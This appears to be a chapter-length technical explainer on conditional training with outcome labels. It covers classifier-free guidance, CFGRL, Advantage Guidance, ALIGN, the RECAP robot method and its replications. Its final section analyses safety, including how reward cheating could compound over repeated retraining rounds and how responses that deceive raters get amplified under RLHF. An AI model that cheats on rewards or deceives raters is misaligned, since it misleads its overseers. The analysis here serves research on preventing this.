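An ideal conditional model treats a requested number as an exact target, not a minimum. Suppose a dataset contains four actions for one state, with advantages of −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the labels are exact. If someone requests an advantage of 1, the model always takes the action with an advantage of 1. It never takes the action with an advantage of 2, even though that action is better.

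Real labels contain errors, which blur this result. If the label $c$ equals the advantage $A$ plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the ideal policy is

$$\pi^{*}(a \mid s, c) \propto \mu(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(c - A)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of actions in the data. The table uses $\sigma = 1$ for the noisy labels.

| Advantage of the action | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Average advantage |
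|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the data | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Request for 1, exact labels | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Request for 1, noisy labels | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| Request for 5, noisy labels | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 1.94 |
| Label for "0 or better" | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Label for "1 or better" | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.33 |

In theory, requesting 5 works very well because the closest available advantage is 2. But labels near 5 are about 400 times rarer than labels near 1, so a real network has hardly any examples to learn this from.

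A binary label with a threshold reduces the problem. The actions worth 1 and 2 both get the good label, so asking for that label never steers the model away from the action worth 2, though the model still chooses between the two in the same proportions as in the data. Raising the threshold improves the average outcome but leaves fewer examples with the good label, here 30% of the data instead of 60%.

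### Strengthening a label with guidance

A developer can also strengthen a label's effect when using the model, without changing the value requested. This technique, called guidance, became standard in image generators. It combines the model's predictions with and without the label. The guided policy is

$$\pi_w(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x, c)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right)^{w}$$

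By Bayes' rule, the ratio in brackets is $p(c \mid x, y)/p(c \mid x)$. The denominator is the same for every response to the prompt and disappears when the probabilities are normalised. With ideal training, this leaves

$$\pi_w(y \mid x) \propto \mu(y \mid x)\,p(c \mid x, y)^{w}$$

A power of 0 gives the unlabelled model and a power of 1 gives ordinary conditional training. For responses A, B and C, which raters call good 20%, 60% and 90% of the time, a power of 2 gives probabilities of about 0.07, 0.37 and 0.56. Ideally, two rounds of labelling and retraining would give the same result, as would RLHF with the matching reward and $\beta = 0.5$. A power of 4 gives 0.005, 0.23 and 0.77, and raises the chance of a good rating to 83%. With guidance, the developer can try all these powers on one trained model.

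Language models produce one token at a time, so guidance has to work on each token's logits:

$$z_{\text{guided}} = z_{\text{no label}} + w\,\big(z_{\text{label}} - z_{\text{no label}}\big)$$

Guiding one token at a time only approximates the formula for whole responses. Suppose half of the recorded responses begin with X and half with Y. X has two equally common continuations, one always rated good and the other always rated bad. Y has only one continuation, which is rated good half of the time. Because X and Y are equally likely to lead to a good rating, guidance with a power of 2 leaves each at 50% and improves only the continuation after X. Applying the same power to whole responses would produce the good response that begins with X two-thirds of the time.

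### CFGRL and its guarantee

Frans and colleagues use guidance to improve robot policies in a method called CFGRL. Their policies start from random numbers and turn them into an action over several small steps, and the network predicts a direction for each step. These directions correspond to gradients of log-probabilities, so multiplying distributions amounts to adding directions:

$$v = v_{\text{no label}} + w\,\big(v_{\text{good}} - v_{\text{no label}}\big)$$

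In the version with learned values, an action gets the good label if its estimated advantage is zero or more, and training leaves out the label 10% of the time.

The improvement guarantee described earlier holds for any non-negative function that increases with the advantage. Raising such a function to a positive power keeps it non-negative and increasing, so the guarantee covers every strength of guidance. The proof is that, within each state, the function gives more weight to actions with higher expected returns, so the weighted average return is at least the original policy's average. A policy that meets this condition in every state also does at least as well as the original over the whole task.

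The guarantee assumes exact advantages and exact sampling. It compares the guided policy only with the unlabelled one, so it doesn't show that a higher power gives a better policy than a lower one. It also doesn't cover requests for an advantage of exactly 1, because the chance of that label rises until the advantage reaches 1 and then falls.

In theory, raising the power should have no effect with CFGRL's own label. An action either passes the threshold or doesn't, so its probability of getting the good label is 1 or 0, and raising either number to a higher power doesn't change it. Frans and colleagues found that changing the power improved results anyway. Trained networks probably learn a less sharp threshold, giving some actions probabilities between 0 and 1, so guidance would still have an effect.

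CFGRL had the highest success rate, or tied for it, on 13 of 17 simulated tasks when compared with several other ways of training a policy from the same value estimates. The power was chosen separately for each task. On one manipulation task, CFGRL succeeded 50.0% of the time, while weighted regression using the same type of policy succeeded 15.6% of the time. Weighted regression needs a new training run for every strength a developer wants to try.

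Another experiment used no value estimates. Each action was labelled with a situation that the robot reached later in the record, and the requested outcome was the goal. Ordinary conditional training corresponds to a power of 1. Raising the power to 3 improved the success rate on 17 of 24 tasks, including from 4% to 30% in one large maze, and lowered it on three. Success sometimes fell again at higher powers, probably because the policy strayed too far from the data.

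### Contrasting good with bad

Guidance can also compare the good label with the bad one:

$$\pi_w(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x, \text{good})}{\pi(y \mid x, \text{bad})}\right)^{w}$$

The ratio is now proportional to the odds of a good rating, which are 0.25 for A, 1.5 for B and 9 for C. With a power of 1, the probabilities of A, B and C become 0.05, 0.19 and 0.76. The chance of a good rating rises to 81%, compared with 63% for the good label alone.

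This makes A much less likely without a negative gradient. Training raised A's probability under the bad label, and the formula divides by that probability at sampling time. The bad examples therefore affect what the model samples even if the labels share no parameters, unlike in plain conditional training. The developer can weaken or remove the effect by lowering $w$, which isn't possible with a penalty already trained into the weights.

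But dividing by small probabilities is risky. Suppose a strange response makes up 0.1% of the data. The model gives it a probability of 0.001 under the good label and, through a small error, 0.00001 under the bad label. The ratio is 100, and with a power of 2 this response would make up about 30% of the output. A high power can amplify errors that would be harmless in ordinary sampling.

There is less evidence that guidance works for language models. Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2026) report in *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* that guidance is uncommon in language models and doesn't reliably improve performance in models that process images and text. They derive the same odds by comparing the model's predictions under a normal prompt with its predictions under a prompt that asks for a wrong answer. But they sample without guidance, and use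 the difference between the predictions to decide which tokens count most in reinforcement learning.

### When the model ignores the request

All of this assumes that the network's predictions depend on the label. Zhou and Levine tested this with a plain advantage-conditioned policy, modelled on the one by Kumar and colleagues. They requested different advantages on the 20 simulated tasks with varied data and estimated the advantage of the actions the policy chose. The estimated advantages barely changed with the request, especially on long and difficult tasks, and were lower than requested when the request was high.

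Two measurements helped to show why. The researchers calculated the training gradient with the true advantages and again with random ones, and found that the two pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity close to 1. Training was therefore teaching the policy nearly the same thing whether or not the labels were correct. They also compared the effect of the label on the action with that of the random starting numbers:

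$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|a(A_{90}, \epsilon) - a(A_{10}, \epsilon)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|a(A_{50}, \epsilon) - a(A_{50}, \epsilon')\|^2}$$

Here $a(A_n, \epsilon)$ is the action produced when the request is the $n$-th percentile of advantages for the state and the random starting numbers are $\epsilon$. For the plain policy, the ratio was below one half, so changing the request from low to high affected the action less than changing the starting numbers did.

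Zhou and Levine attribute the problem to the data, which usually contain only one action for each state. In those states, the network can reduce most of its loss by learning which actions are typical, and it never trains on both a better and a worse action. The policy's architecture wasn't an obvious cause, since the advantage already multiplied the signals in every layer, a design that had helped earlier agents. A transformer with more than twice as many parameters varied its actions more, but its gradients still hardly depended on the label and its success rate didn't improve.

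Their method, Advantage Guidance, makes two changes to training. The first is a residual model, which adds the predictions of two networks:

$$v(x_t, t, s, c) = v_{\text{ref}}(x_t, t, s) + v_{\text{res}}(x_t, t, s, c)$$

where $x_t$ is the partly formed action at step $t$. The reference network learns ordinary imitation without labels. The residual network then has to learn mainly what the label adds.

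The second change is to train on imagined actions. For each recorded state, the reference policy produces seven more actions, and the value networks estimate their advantages. The model trains on these just as it does on recorded actions, so it has eight differently labelled actions for the same state. The labels are standardised within each state, so a label of 1 always means one standard deviation better than that state's average. Both changes made the actions depend more on the request, and they worked best together. Three imagined actions were too few, and more than about seven helped little more.

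At use, the method contrasts a request for +1 with a request for −1. If the label is normally distributed around the advantage, the terms containing $A^2$ cancel in the ratio of the two conditional policies:

$$\log \frac{\pi(a \mid s, c_+)}{\pi(a \mid s, c_-)} = \frac{(c_+ - c_-)\,A}{\sigma^2} + \text{a constant for each state}$$

The guided policy is therefore proportional to $\mu(a \mid s)\exp(A/\beta)$ with $\beta = \sigma^2 / \big(w(c_+ - c_-)\big)$, which is the ideal result of RLHF with the advantage as the reward. The effect is clear in the earlier example with four actions and $\sigma = 1$:

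| Advantage of the action | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for 1 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| Request for 1, ordinary guidance with power 4 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| Contrast of +1 with −1, power 1 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 1.69 |

Ordinary guidance makes the model match the requested outcome more closely and makes the best action rarer than it was in the data. Contrasting the two requests favours the best action, even though both requested values are common.

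The formula predicts poorly how strong the effect will be in practice. On the tasks with varied data, Zhou and Levine set $\sigma$ to 0.1, which with a power of 1 gives $\beta = 0.005$, a value at which an ideal model would almost always choose the best available action. The method also worked with $\sigma = 0$, which the derivation doesn't allow. Developers therefore have to find a suitable power by testing.

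The results below are success rates in percent, averaged over ten runs. EDP trains the policy directly to choose actions with high estimated values. All methods used the same value estimates.

| | Advantage Guidance | EDP | CFGRL | Filtered fine-tuning | Plain advantage labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single cube (5 tasks) | 94.9 | 99.0 | 84.9 | 75.7 | 91.8 |
| Two cubes (5) | 7.9 | 5.8 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
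| Scene (5) | 86.0 | 73.8 | 92.9 | 89.9 | 91.5 |
| Puzzle (5) | 79.3 | 63.8 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Single block (1) | 95.9 | 79.5 | 77.9 | 75.1 | 73.5 |
| Two blocks (2) | 91.4 | 84.0 | 76.5 | 55.4 | 61.8 |
| Chamber (3) | 73.3 | 54.6 | 61.8 | 48.7 | 46.3 |

Advantage Guidance came first in five of the seven groups. Across the first 20 tasks, it beat plain advantage labels by about 20 points on average, but almost all of that lead came from the puzzle. It did worse than plain labels on the scene tasks, mainly because of one task where it succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 80% for plain labels. Its lead was more consistent on the last six tasks, which have narrow demonstration data. The contrast itself also mattered most on those six, while on the other 20 a single well-chosen request to the same trained model did about as well.

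A simpler alternative is to sample several actions from an imitation policy and take the one with the highest estimated value. With enough samples, this slightly outperformed Advantage Guidance on the first 20 tasks but required much more computation. On the other six, it did worse even with many samples. All 26 tasks are simulated, and Zhou and Levine did not establish how well the method works when advantage estimates are noisy.

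### Getting the label to the right part of the network

A label can also lose its effect as it passes through a large model. *ALIGN* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) studies this with real robots. The model processes camera images and a written instruction, and a separate action component produces the movements. Developers often add the words "Advantage: positive" to the instruction, so the label has to pass through the language part before it can affect a movement. ALIGN instead uses the label to rescale the signals in every layer of the action component.

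The researchers trained each policy on 100 ordinary demonstrations and 100 with deliberate mistakes and retries, then gave it 30 attempts. This table gives the success rates in percent, and the labels were the same in every row.

| How the label enters the model | Stacking bowls | Hanging a key |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the instruction | 70.0 | 40.0 |
| Extra token after the images and text | 76.7 | 53.3 |
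| Added once to the action inputs | 76.7 | 40.0 |
| Added in every layer of the action component | 83.3 | 40.0 |
| Rescaling every layer (ALIGN) | 90.0 | 56.7 |

The uncertainty is large because there were so few attempts. For bowl stacking, the 95% intervals overlap, running from 52% to 83% for the written label and from 74% to 97% for ALIGN. However, a separate measurement supports the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues kept the images and starting numbers fixed, changed only the label, and checked whether the predicted movement shifted consistently across many situations. Policies whose predictions shifted more consistently generally succeeded more often.

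Wang and colleagues also changed how the labels are made. A common approach estimates the robot's progress at two moments, subtracts one estimate from the other and applies a threshold, so small errors near the threshold can flip a label. ALIGN trains a classifier to judge directly from two video frames whether the second shows enough progress. Its labels matched human annotations better than those of two threshold-based methods, although only slightly better than one of them on key hanging. Adding a third, middle label lowered the success rate on both tasks. They caution that their labels measure progress and aren't calibrated advantages.

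### Checks before relying on the label

The basic check is to request several reward levels on the same prompts and plot the achieved reward against the requested one. A flat line suggests that the model ignores the label. When Zhou and Levine varied the request to the plain policy from 0.5 to 3 standard deviations above the average, its success rate hardly changed. A line that rises and then falls shows where requests go beyond the range the model can handle. The best request is the one with the highest achieved reward, which may not be the highest level on the scale. With pass/fail rewards and 200 prompts per level, differences of less than about 10 percentage points could be chance.

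Shuffling the labels at random tests whether the model uses them, without generating any responses. The developer calculates the loss on held-out responses with their true labels, then again with the labels shuffled. For an ideal model of responses A, B and C, the loss is 0.86 with the true labels and 1.25 with shuffled ones. If the two losses are equal, the model isn't using the label. In long responses the difference may be a tiny part of the total loss, so the comparison needs many examples and should use the same responses both times. Training a second model on shuffled labels is a stricter test. If the second model performs as well as the first, any improvement came from the extra training and not from the labels.

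A comparison with filtered fine-tuning shows whether the bad examples are worth keeping. Both models need the same starting point, the same labels and a similar amount of training. In Zhou and Levine's experiments, plain advantage labels did only slightly better than filtering on average, while the version that responded to requests did much better. Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison on a third robot, which had to open a wardrobe door. ALIGN succeeded in 43 of 50 attempts and filtering in 38, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The filter had removed only 5.7% of the video frames, so ALIGN had little extra data to learn from.

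Someone should read the outputs at the highest and lowest requests, and at any guidance strength the developer plans to use. Repetition, unusual length and near-identical answers to different prompts are signs that the request is too extreme or the guidance too strong. A different rater or test from the one that produced the labels should score the outputs, because a high request can also select for responses that fool the original rater.

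## Learning from successes and failures on robots

In November 2025, Physical Intelligence, a company that develops general-purpose robot models, introduced RECAP, an unusually complete application of outcome labels. The company used it to train the model π∗0.6, without preference pairs, on demonstrations, the robot's own attempts, and corrections by people who took over the controls partway through an attempt.

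π∗0.6 receives camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and a written instruction, and outputs joint movements at 50 steps per second. Imitating demonstrations makes such a model succeed some of the time but not reliably. In an account on the company's website, Amin and colleagues explain that a small mistake puts the robot in a situation slightly different from those in the demonstrations, where it is likely to make a bigger one. The robot's own attempts do cover these situations, but plain imitation of them would teach the model to repeat its mistakes.

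### From an outcome to a label for each action

A person first marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Amin and colleagues turn this mark into a reward for every step:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the end of a success} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the end of a failure} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

The return-to-go in a successful attempt is therefore minus the number of steps left, so faster successes earn a higher return. In a failed attempt it is much lower because $C_{\text{fail}}$ is large.

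A second, smaller network, the value function, learns to predict this return from the images and the instruction. It is trained with the cross-entropy loss to predict a probability for each of 201 bins, which cover the range of possible returns. The value $V(o_t)$ of the observation $o_t$ is the average of the bins, weighted by these probabilities. The developers rescale returns to lie between −1 and 0 for each task, because some tasks take much longer than others.

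The advantage of an action then compares the predictions at two moments, 50 steps or about one second apart:

$$A_t = \sum_{i=t}^{t+49} r_i + V(o_{t+50}) - V(o_t)$$

Ignoring the rescaling, suppose the value function predicts 400 more steps. If it predicts 330 more 50 steps later, the robot has progressed faster than expected and the advantage is −50 − 330 + 400 = +20. If it predicts 380 more instead, the advantage is −30.

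This lets an action get a different label from the attempt as a whole. A robot making espresso may grasp the metal filter holder at a bad angle and only later fail to insert it into the machine. A good value function's estimate drops at the grasp, so the grasp gets a low advantage but the competent movements before it don't.

Actions above a threshold get the text "Advantage: positive" and the rest get "Advantage: negative". The developers chose the threshold so that about 30% of the pre-training data and about 40% of the robot's attempts in later rounds were labelled positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, which the robot already did reliably but slowly, they lowered the share to 10%. They relied mainly on this threshold to control selectivity, because strong guidance could make the robot's movements too aggressive.

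The value function labels the robot's own actions, but human corrections in the same attempt always get the positive label, on the assumption that an expert's corrections are good.

### Training, use and further rounds

The policy trains on all of this data with the ordinary imitation loss. The label appears after the instruction and before the actions, and is left out 30% of the time during training. When the policy is used, its input always contains "Advantage: positive".

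The company first applied this procedure to tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots, so the model had seen the labels before it was fine-tuned for any one task. The company then fine-tuned the model on demonstrations of one task, all labelled positive, and let the robot practise. After each round of practice, it retrained both networks on all the data collected for the task. It started each time from the pre-trained versions, which helped to prevent the models from drifting over several rounds.

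### Why not policy gradients or weighted regression

PPO and similar policy-gradient methods adjust the probability of an action, so they have to calculate that probability. π∗0.6, like CFGRL's policies, uses flow matching, which starts from random numbers and turns them into an action in small steps. This makes the exact probability of the finished action impractical to calculate, so PPO has to use an approximation. Conditional training avoids this problem because it uses the usual flow-matching loss with one more input.

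Weighted regression would also work with that loss, but Amin and colleagues rejected it because it makes little use of poor attempts.

The developers compared RECAP, weighted regression and PPO on T-shirts and shorts, using the same robot data. RECAP had by far the highest throughput (successful completions per hour). Weighted regression reached a reasonable success rate but produced a much slower policy. PPO was stable only with very small updates, and then it improved little. Neither weighted regression nor PPO clearly beat the model trained only on demonstrations of the task.

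The shared data slightly favoured the two alternatives, since RECAP had collected it with improving policies, but the comparison otherwise favoured RECAP. The alternatives started from π0.6, an earlier model pre-trained without advantage labels, and the developers had set a stricter threshold only for this task, to increase speed. The experiment also left out filtered fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether the failed attempts helped.

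### What the developer measured

| Task | Time limit | Data from practice |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | Two rounds of 300 attempts, no corrections |
| Folding 11 kinds of laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 500 s | 450 attempts, plus 287 with corrections |
| Making a double espresso | 200 s | One round: 414 attempts, plus 429 with corrections |
| Assembling, labelling and stacking a box | 600 s | Two rounds, each with 600 attempts, plus 360 with corrections |

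The baselines were two earlier models, π0.5 and π0.6, and two earlier stages of π∗0.6, one after pre-training and one after fine-tuning on demonstrations of the task. The final model did better than all four on every task, and its success rate was above 90% on every task except the varied laundry.

The claim that RECAP "more than doubles" throughput applies to the varied laundry and espresso tasks, where the baseline is the same model after fine-tuning on demonstrations. The final model also learned from hundreds of extra attempts and human corrections, so the figure measures the benefit of the whole practice stage, not of the labels alone.

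Throughput also combines speed with success. On T-shirts and shorts, it rose by 50% over two rounds, but the success rate had already passed 90% after the first, so the second round mainly made the robot faster. Box assembly got slower in the first round but reached about twice its original throughput after the second.

The paper says failures fell by about half on the two hardest tasks, while the website says the success rate for espresso more than doubled through practice. The two claims can't both describe the espresso result. If the success rate more than doubled to above 90%, it started below 50%, and failures fell by a factor of at least five.

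A separate test targeted one mistake, folding a T-shirt with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. According to the main text, this required no human corrections, but the appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections for the same experiment.

Physical Intelligence ran all these evaluations itself, and human raters judged success. It also reports that the robot made espresso for 13 hours and folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for more than two hours. These runs show endurance but aren't a controlled comparison. The peer-reviewed version, *π∗₀.₆* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026), appeared at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems in July 2026.

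### What other groups reproduced

*RePO-VLA* (2026), a paper on teaching robots to recover from mistakes, notes that the method's official code and checkpoints weren't available at the time of submission. Other groups have therefore rebuilt the method, usually on the older model π0.5 and without the large labelled pre-training stage. They kept the positive and negative labels but changed details such as their format. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), on humanoid robots in shops, writes "Advantage=True" in the instruction, while *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study of 96 robots, uses special tokens instead of words.

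O'Mahoney and Havoutis (2026), in *DistAL*, reproduced a gain on real hardware. They labelled 30% of actions positive and used only 50 practice attempts per task. They criticise RECAP for using a reward that depends only on time and the final outcome. A firm grasp and one about to slip can look equally far along the task, and the value function has to learn the difference from failures that happen much later.

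They replaced the fixed penalty of −1 per step with a measure of how unfamiliar the camera images look:

$$r_t = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \|f(o_t) - z_j\|$$

where $f(o_t)$ is a numerical summary of the current images and $z_1, \dots, z_k$ are the $k = 10$ most similar summaries from the data that trained the original policy. The large penalty for failure stays, so a robot can't get a high return just by remaining in familiar positions.

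| Success rate, % | Removing a pen lid | Unplugging a network cable |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 42 | 46 |
| RECAP-style reward | 48 | 72 |
| DistAL | 52 | 87 |

With 50 attempts per task, the improvement from 46% to 72% is unlikely to be chance. The further rise to 87% is less certain, and exactly 50 attempts can't produce a rate of 87%. On the pen lid task, O'Mahoney and Havoutis treat the two rewards as tied. The failures there were slipped grasps, which were hardly visible on camera.

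In O'Mahoney and Havoutis's simulated tests, the RECAP-style labels raised success under changed camera positions from 41.5% to 61.9%, but lowered it from 77.8% to 64.0% when objects were in a different layout and from 76.6% to 65.2% when instructions were worded differently. Success fell by nearly the same amounts with DistAL, so the new reward didn't cause the drops. They suspect that the layout and wording changes left the scene looking familiar while requiring different behaviour, which makes success and failure hard to tell apart early.

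### When human corrections are not good

*ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics and three universities, questions RECAP's rule of labelling all corrections as positive. Its operators use their whole body to control a humanoid robot with dexterous hands. When they took over, they often hesitated, pulled the hand back or needed time to adjust to the robot's position. Labelling all of this as positive would teach the robot to hesitate too.

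ROVE uses the value function to label corrections like any other data. It places the failure penalty at the end of the operator's adjustment period, so everything up to that point counts as part of the failure. ROVE also makes its value function optimistic by giving more weight to errors where the outcome was better than predicted. If half of the records from a situation return −100 and half return −300, an ordinary value function learns −200, while one with ROVE's setting learns −160, which is closer to what a good recovery can achieve.

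Over three rounds, ROVE's success rate rose from 45% to 80% at erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread in a toaster. Its average success rate was also higher than that of a version of RECAP that labelled corrections positive after the adjustment period. Simply imitating the corrections did worse than using no practice data. Each policy had only 20 attempts at the whiteboard task and 30 at the toaster task, so one whiteboard attempt changes the success rate by 5 percentage points.

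In simulation, clean corrections produced the opposite result. *SimPT* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used a motion-planning program to supply the corrections and tested each method 1,400 times across seven tasks. Imitating the corrections succeeded in 82.1% of trials, compared with 76.5% for RECAP and 67.3% for the starting policy. DPO with an added imitation loss, trained on pairs of failed and corrected movements, lowered the success rate to 63.1%. Labels seem to be most useful when corrections vary in quality, since a developer with consistently good corrections can just train the model to imitate them.

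### Whether the failed attempts helped

Two of these studies suggest that keeping failures can be better than filtering them out. In ROVE's experiments, training with labels worked better than fine-tuning on data filtered with the same value function. In O'Mahoney and Havoutis's simulations, fine-tuning on successes alone left the average at 74.8%, about the same as the starting policy's 75.1%, while training with RECAP-style labels raised it to 77.2%.

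Kripner and Straka (2026) found no benefit in a larger test on a single task, reported in *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*. They trained a simulated arm to move a chess king between named squares, adding 1,000 of the arm's own attempts, about a third of them successful, to 1,000 demonstrations. They tested each policy 1,000 times.

| Training data | Success rate, % |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 29.9 |
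| Successful attempts added | 32.9 |
| All attempts added, labels from a value function | 30.0 |
| All attempts added, labels from the final outcome | 29.8 |

The uncertainty is about 3 points, so none of these differences is clear. The policy did respond to the outcome labels, succeeding 30% of the time when asked for a positive outcome and 24% when asked for a negative one. But training on demonstrations alone also achieved 30%, so the labels taught the policy to do worse on request but didn't improve its best result.

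One problem was that a large value function memorised its training records and did no better than chance on new ones, so Kripner and Straka switched to a smaller network and trained it for less time. Their threshold may also have weakened the labels. RECAP's main text gives the pre-training threshold as the 30th percentile, but according to its appendix about 30% of the data is positive, which would put the threshold at the 70th percentile. Kripner and Straka used the 30th, and 48% of the frames in failed attempts were labelled positive. The threshold can't explain the whole result, though, because labels based on the final outcome did no better.

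Their experiment also lacked RECAP's labelled pre-training and, in these comparisons, its corrections. Wang and colleagues also found that value estimates were unreliable when data were limited. They had each value function label only records it hadn't trained on, and they smoothed its predictions over time. These changes raised success at inserting a real network cable from 18 to 24 out of 25 attempts.

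### What carries over to language models

RECAP's way of combining data would suit a language model. A developer may have answers written by experts, individually rated answers from the model, and answers edited by people, and can label all three without forming pairs. ROVE's result is a reason to rate the edited answers too, since an edit isn't always an improvement.

Labels for individual actions could help agents that work over many turns. When an agent deletes the wrong file after nine correct tool calls, as in the earlier example, a value function that predicts the chance of success after each call could mark only the deletion as bad. The value function would have to be accurate on records it hadn't seen, which was already difficult for the chess robot.

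The objection to policy gradients doesn't apply to standard language models. They calculate the exact probability of every token, so PPO and GRPO don't need the kind of approximation that flow matching requires. New attempts are also much easier to collect than on a robot, since a language model can write thousands of answers for a program to check, so developers have less need to reuse old failures.

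RECAP's reward has no direct equivalent for a single written answer either. Taking fewer steps to fold a shirt is an improvement, but a penalty for every token would favour short answers whether or not they were better.

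## What the method does and does not do for safety

Some researchers expect conditional training to be safer than RLHF because a conditional model learns to imitate responses that earned a given rating, not to find whatever earns the highest one. Conditional training also avoids the negative gradient that made models refuse less in the DPO experiments described earlier. But a conditional model reproduces its raters' mistakes and can still produce the bad responses it learned.

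### The argument for staying near the data

RLHF trains a model towards the text that scores highest, including text that scores well only because it exploits a weakness in the rater. With conditional training, a developer can request a rating that ordinary good responses often earn, so most of the examples the model imitates should have earned that rating without exploiting such a weakness. Conditional training also preserves more of the variety in the training data than RLHF does.

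*Safety considerations for online generative modeling* (Marks, 2022) compares two ways of getting a picture of a cat. One is to adjust an image until a classifier is as confident as possible that it shows a cat, which produces a jumble of whiskers, ears and fur. The other is to give the caption "cat" to an image generator trained on captioned pictures, which produces a normal cat.

Marks expects a similar difference between agents. If the people in the training records never knocked over a vase, an agent that imitates their high-scoring attempts is unlikely to knock one over, even if doing so wouldn't lower its reward. For the same reason, it should be less likely to cheat on its reward, deceive people or resist being switched off. It also can't break anything during training, because it learns from records instead of acting. However, it can't do much better than the best people in the data.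 Marks offers this as a suggestive argument that needs to be tested in experiments.

### A limit on rare outputs

The idea of staying near the data has an exact form. Let $q$ be the share of the data for a prompt that earned the requested label. Bayes' rule gives the ideal conditional model, and no response can earn the label with a probability above 1, so

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x, c) = \frac{\mu(y \mid x)\,p(c \mid x, y)}{q} \leq \frac{\mu(y \mid x)}{q}$$

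Conditioning on the top fraction $q$ of responses therefore multiplies the probability of any response, or group of responses, by at most $1/q$. If a developer requests the top 1%, an output that makes up one in a million of the original responses can make up at most one in ten thousand of the new ones. Average harm can also increase by at most a factor of $1/q$. Even if the ratings miss some kind of harm entirely, requesting the top 1% can make it at most 100 times as common as it was in the data. A policy that samples from the top share of a familiar distribution in this way is called a quantilizer.

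How selective the developer is does not by itself limit how much RLHF can raise a response's probability. Suppose a response that the original model produces once in a million times has a reward 2 points higher than every other response. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal RLHF model multiplies its odds by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, and produces it 99.8% of the time.

Some techniques in earlier sections weaken or remove the limit. Guidance with a power $w$ above 1 raises it to $1/q^w$, so with a power of 2 and a request for the top 1%, the one-in-a-million response could become a one-in-a-hundred response. Contrasting the good label with the bad one removes the limit, because the odds of a good rating can be arbitrarily high.

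Labelling individual actions also weakens the limit on how much more likely a behaviour can become. The developers of π∗0.6 labelled about 40% of the robot's actions in practice as positive, so each action can become up to 2.5 times as likely. If the share is the same in every situation, a particular sequence of ten actions can become up to about 9,500 times as likely. A reader's comment on Marks's post makes the same objection to quantilizers in general, that many steps which each look human can add up to a plan no human would follow.

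### Where the limit fails

A trained network only approximates the ideal distribution, and the loss does little to enforce the one-in-ten-thousand limit. If the network moves 0.1% of its probability, ten times the limit, to responses that never occur in the data, its average loss rises by only 0.001, while the total loss on a long response may be around 300.

The approximation is likely to be worst in unfamiliar situations. An agent that drifts too close to the vase has no records of people in that position to draw on, so its next action is hard to predict. Marks accepts this but notes that image and text generators still tend to produce normal-looking output when given nonsense prompts, and treats this as weak evidence that such agents would stay predictable.

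No limit applies when the requested reward is beyond those in the data, because $q$ is zero. Marks therefore prefers to request a percentile of past rewards, which always corresponds to existing attempts.

Repeated rounds of training are a more serious problem, because each round multiplies the limit again. Marks considers an agent that practises, adds its own attempts to the data and retrains. Suppose it stores 10,000 attempts and aims for the top 5%, and one attempt by chance earns a huge reward by cheating. Marks argues that the agent won't suddenly start cheating, because a policy that always cheated would fail to predict 499 of the 500 attempts in the top group. A commenter counters that one enormous reward would change the model's estimate of what rewards are possible, so it would immediately aim for rewards that large. Marks replies that the method imitates past attempts with the target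 reward and doesn't plan how to reach it. The program also sets the target at a percentile of the stored rewards, which one extreme value hardly changes.

For an ideal model, Marks is right about the first round. But cheating then grows twentyfold in each round, which is the limit for the top 5%. The table shows how many of the 10,000 stored attempts involve cheating if cheating always earns a top reward. In the second row, half of the data always comes from the original human records, as Marks suggests.

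| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts replaced each round | 1 | 20 | 400 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Half always from humans | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 5,000 |

Keeping the human data delays the change by about a round but doesn't prevent it. The delay is useful only if somebody notices the cheating while it is rare. After the first round without human data, a reviewer who checks 100 random attempts has an 18% chance of seeing any cheating. Checking 100 of the 500 best-rated attempts instead raises the chance to about 98%, so reviewers should concentrate on the attempts that the next round will imitate.

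### A rater who can be fooled

The limit helps most against outputs that are extremely rare in the data, and much less against moderately common responses that raters like for the wrong reasons.

Suppose 5% of the responses to a prompt are excellent and 1% are deceptive, for example because they hide an error behind a confident explanation. The top rating goes to 60% of the excellent responses, to 90% of the deceptive ones because they were written to impress, and to no others. Top-rated excellent responses then make up 3% of the data and top-rated deceptive ones 0.9%, so 23% of the top-rated responses (0.9 / 3.9) are deceptive.

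Here $q$ is 3.9%, so the limit is 25.6 times as common. Deceptive responses become 23 times as common, which is close to the limit. The table compares this request with some alternatives, in percent.

| | Excellent | Deceptive | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 5 | 1 | 94 |
| Top rating requested | 77 | 23 | 0 |
| Two top ratings required, same weakness | 69 | 31 | 0 |
| RLHF, reward = chance of a top rating, β = 0.1 | 20 | 79 | 1 |
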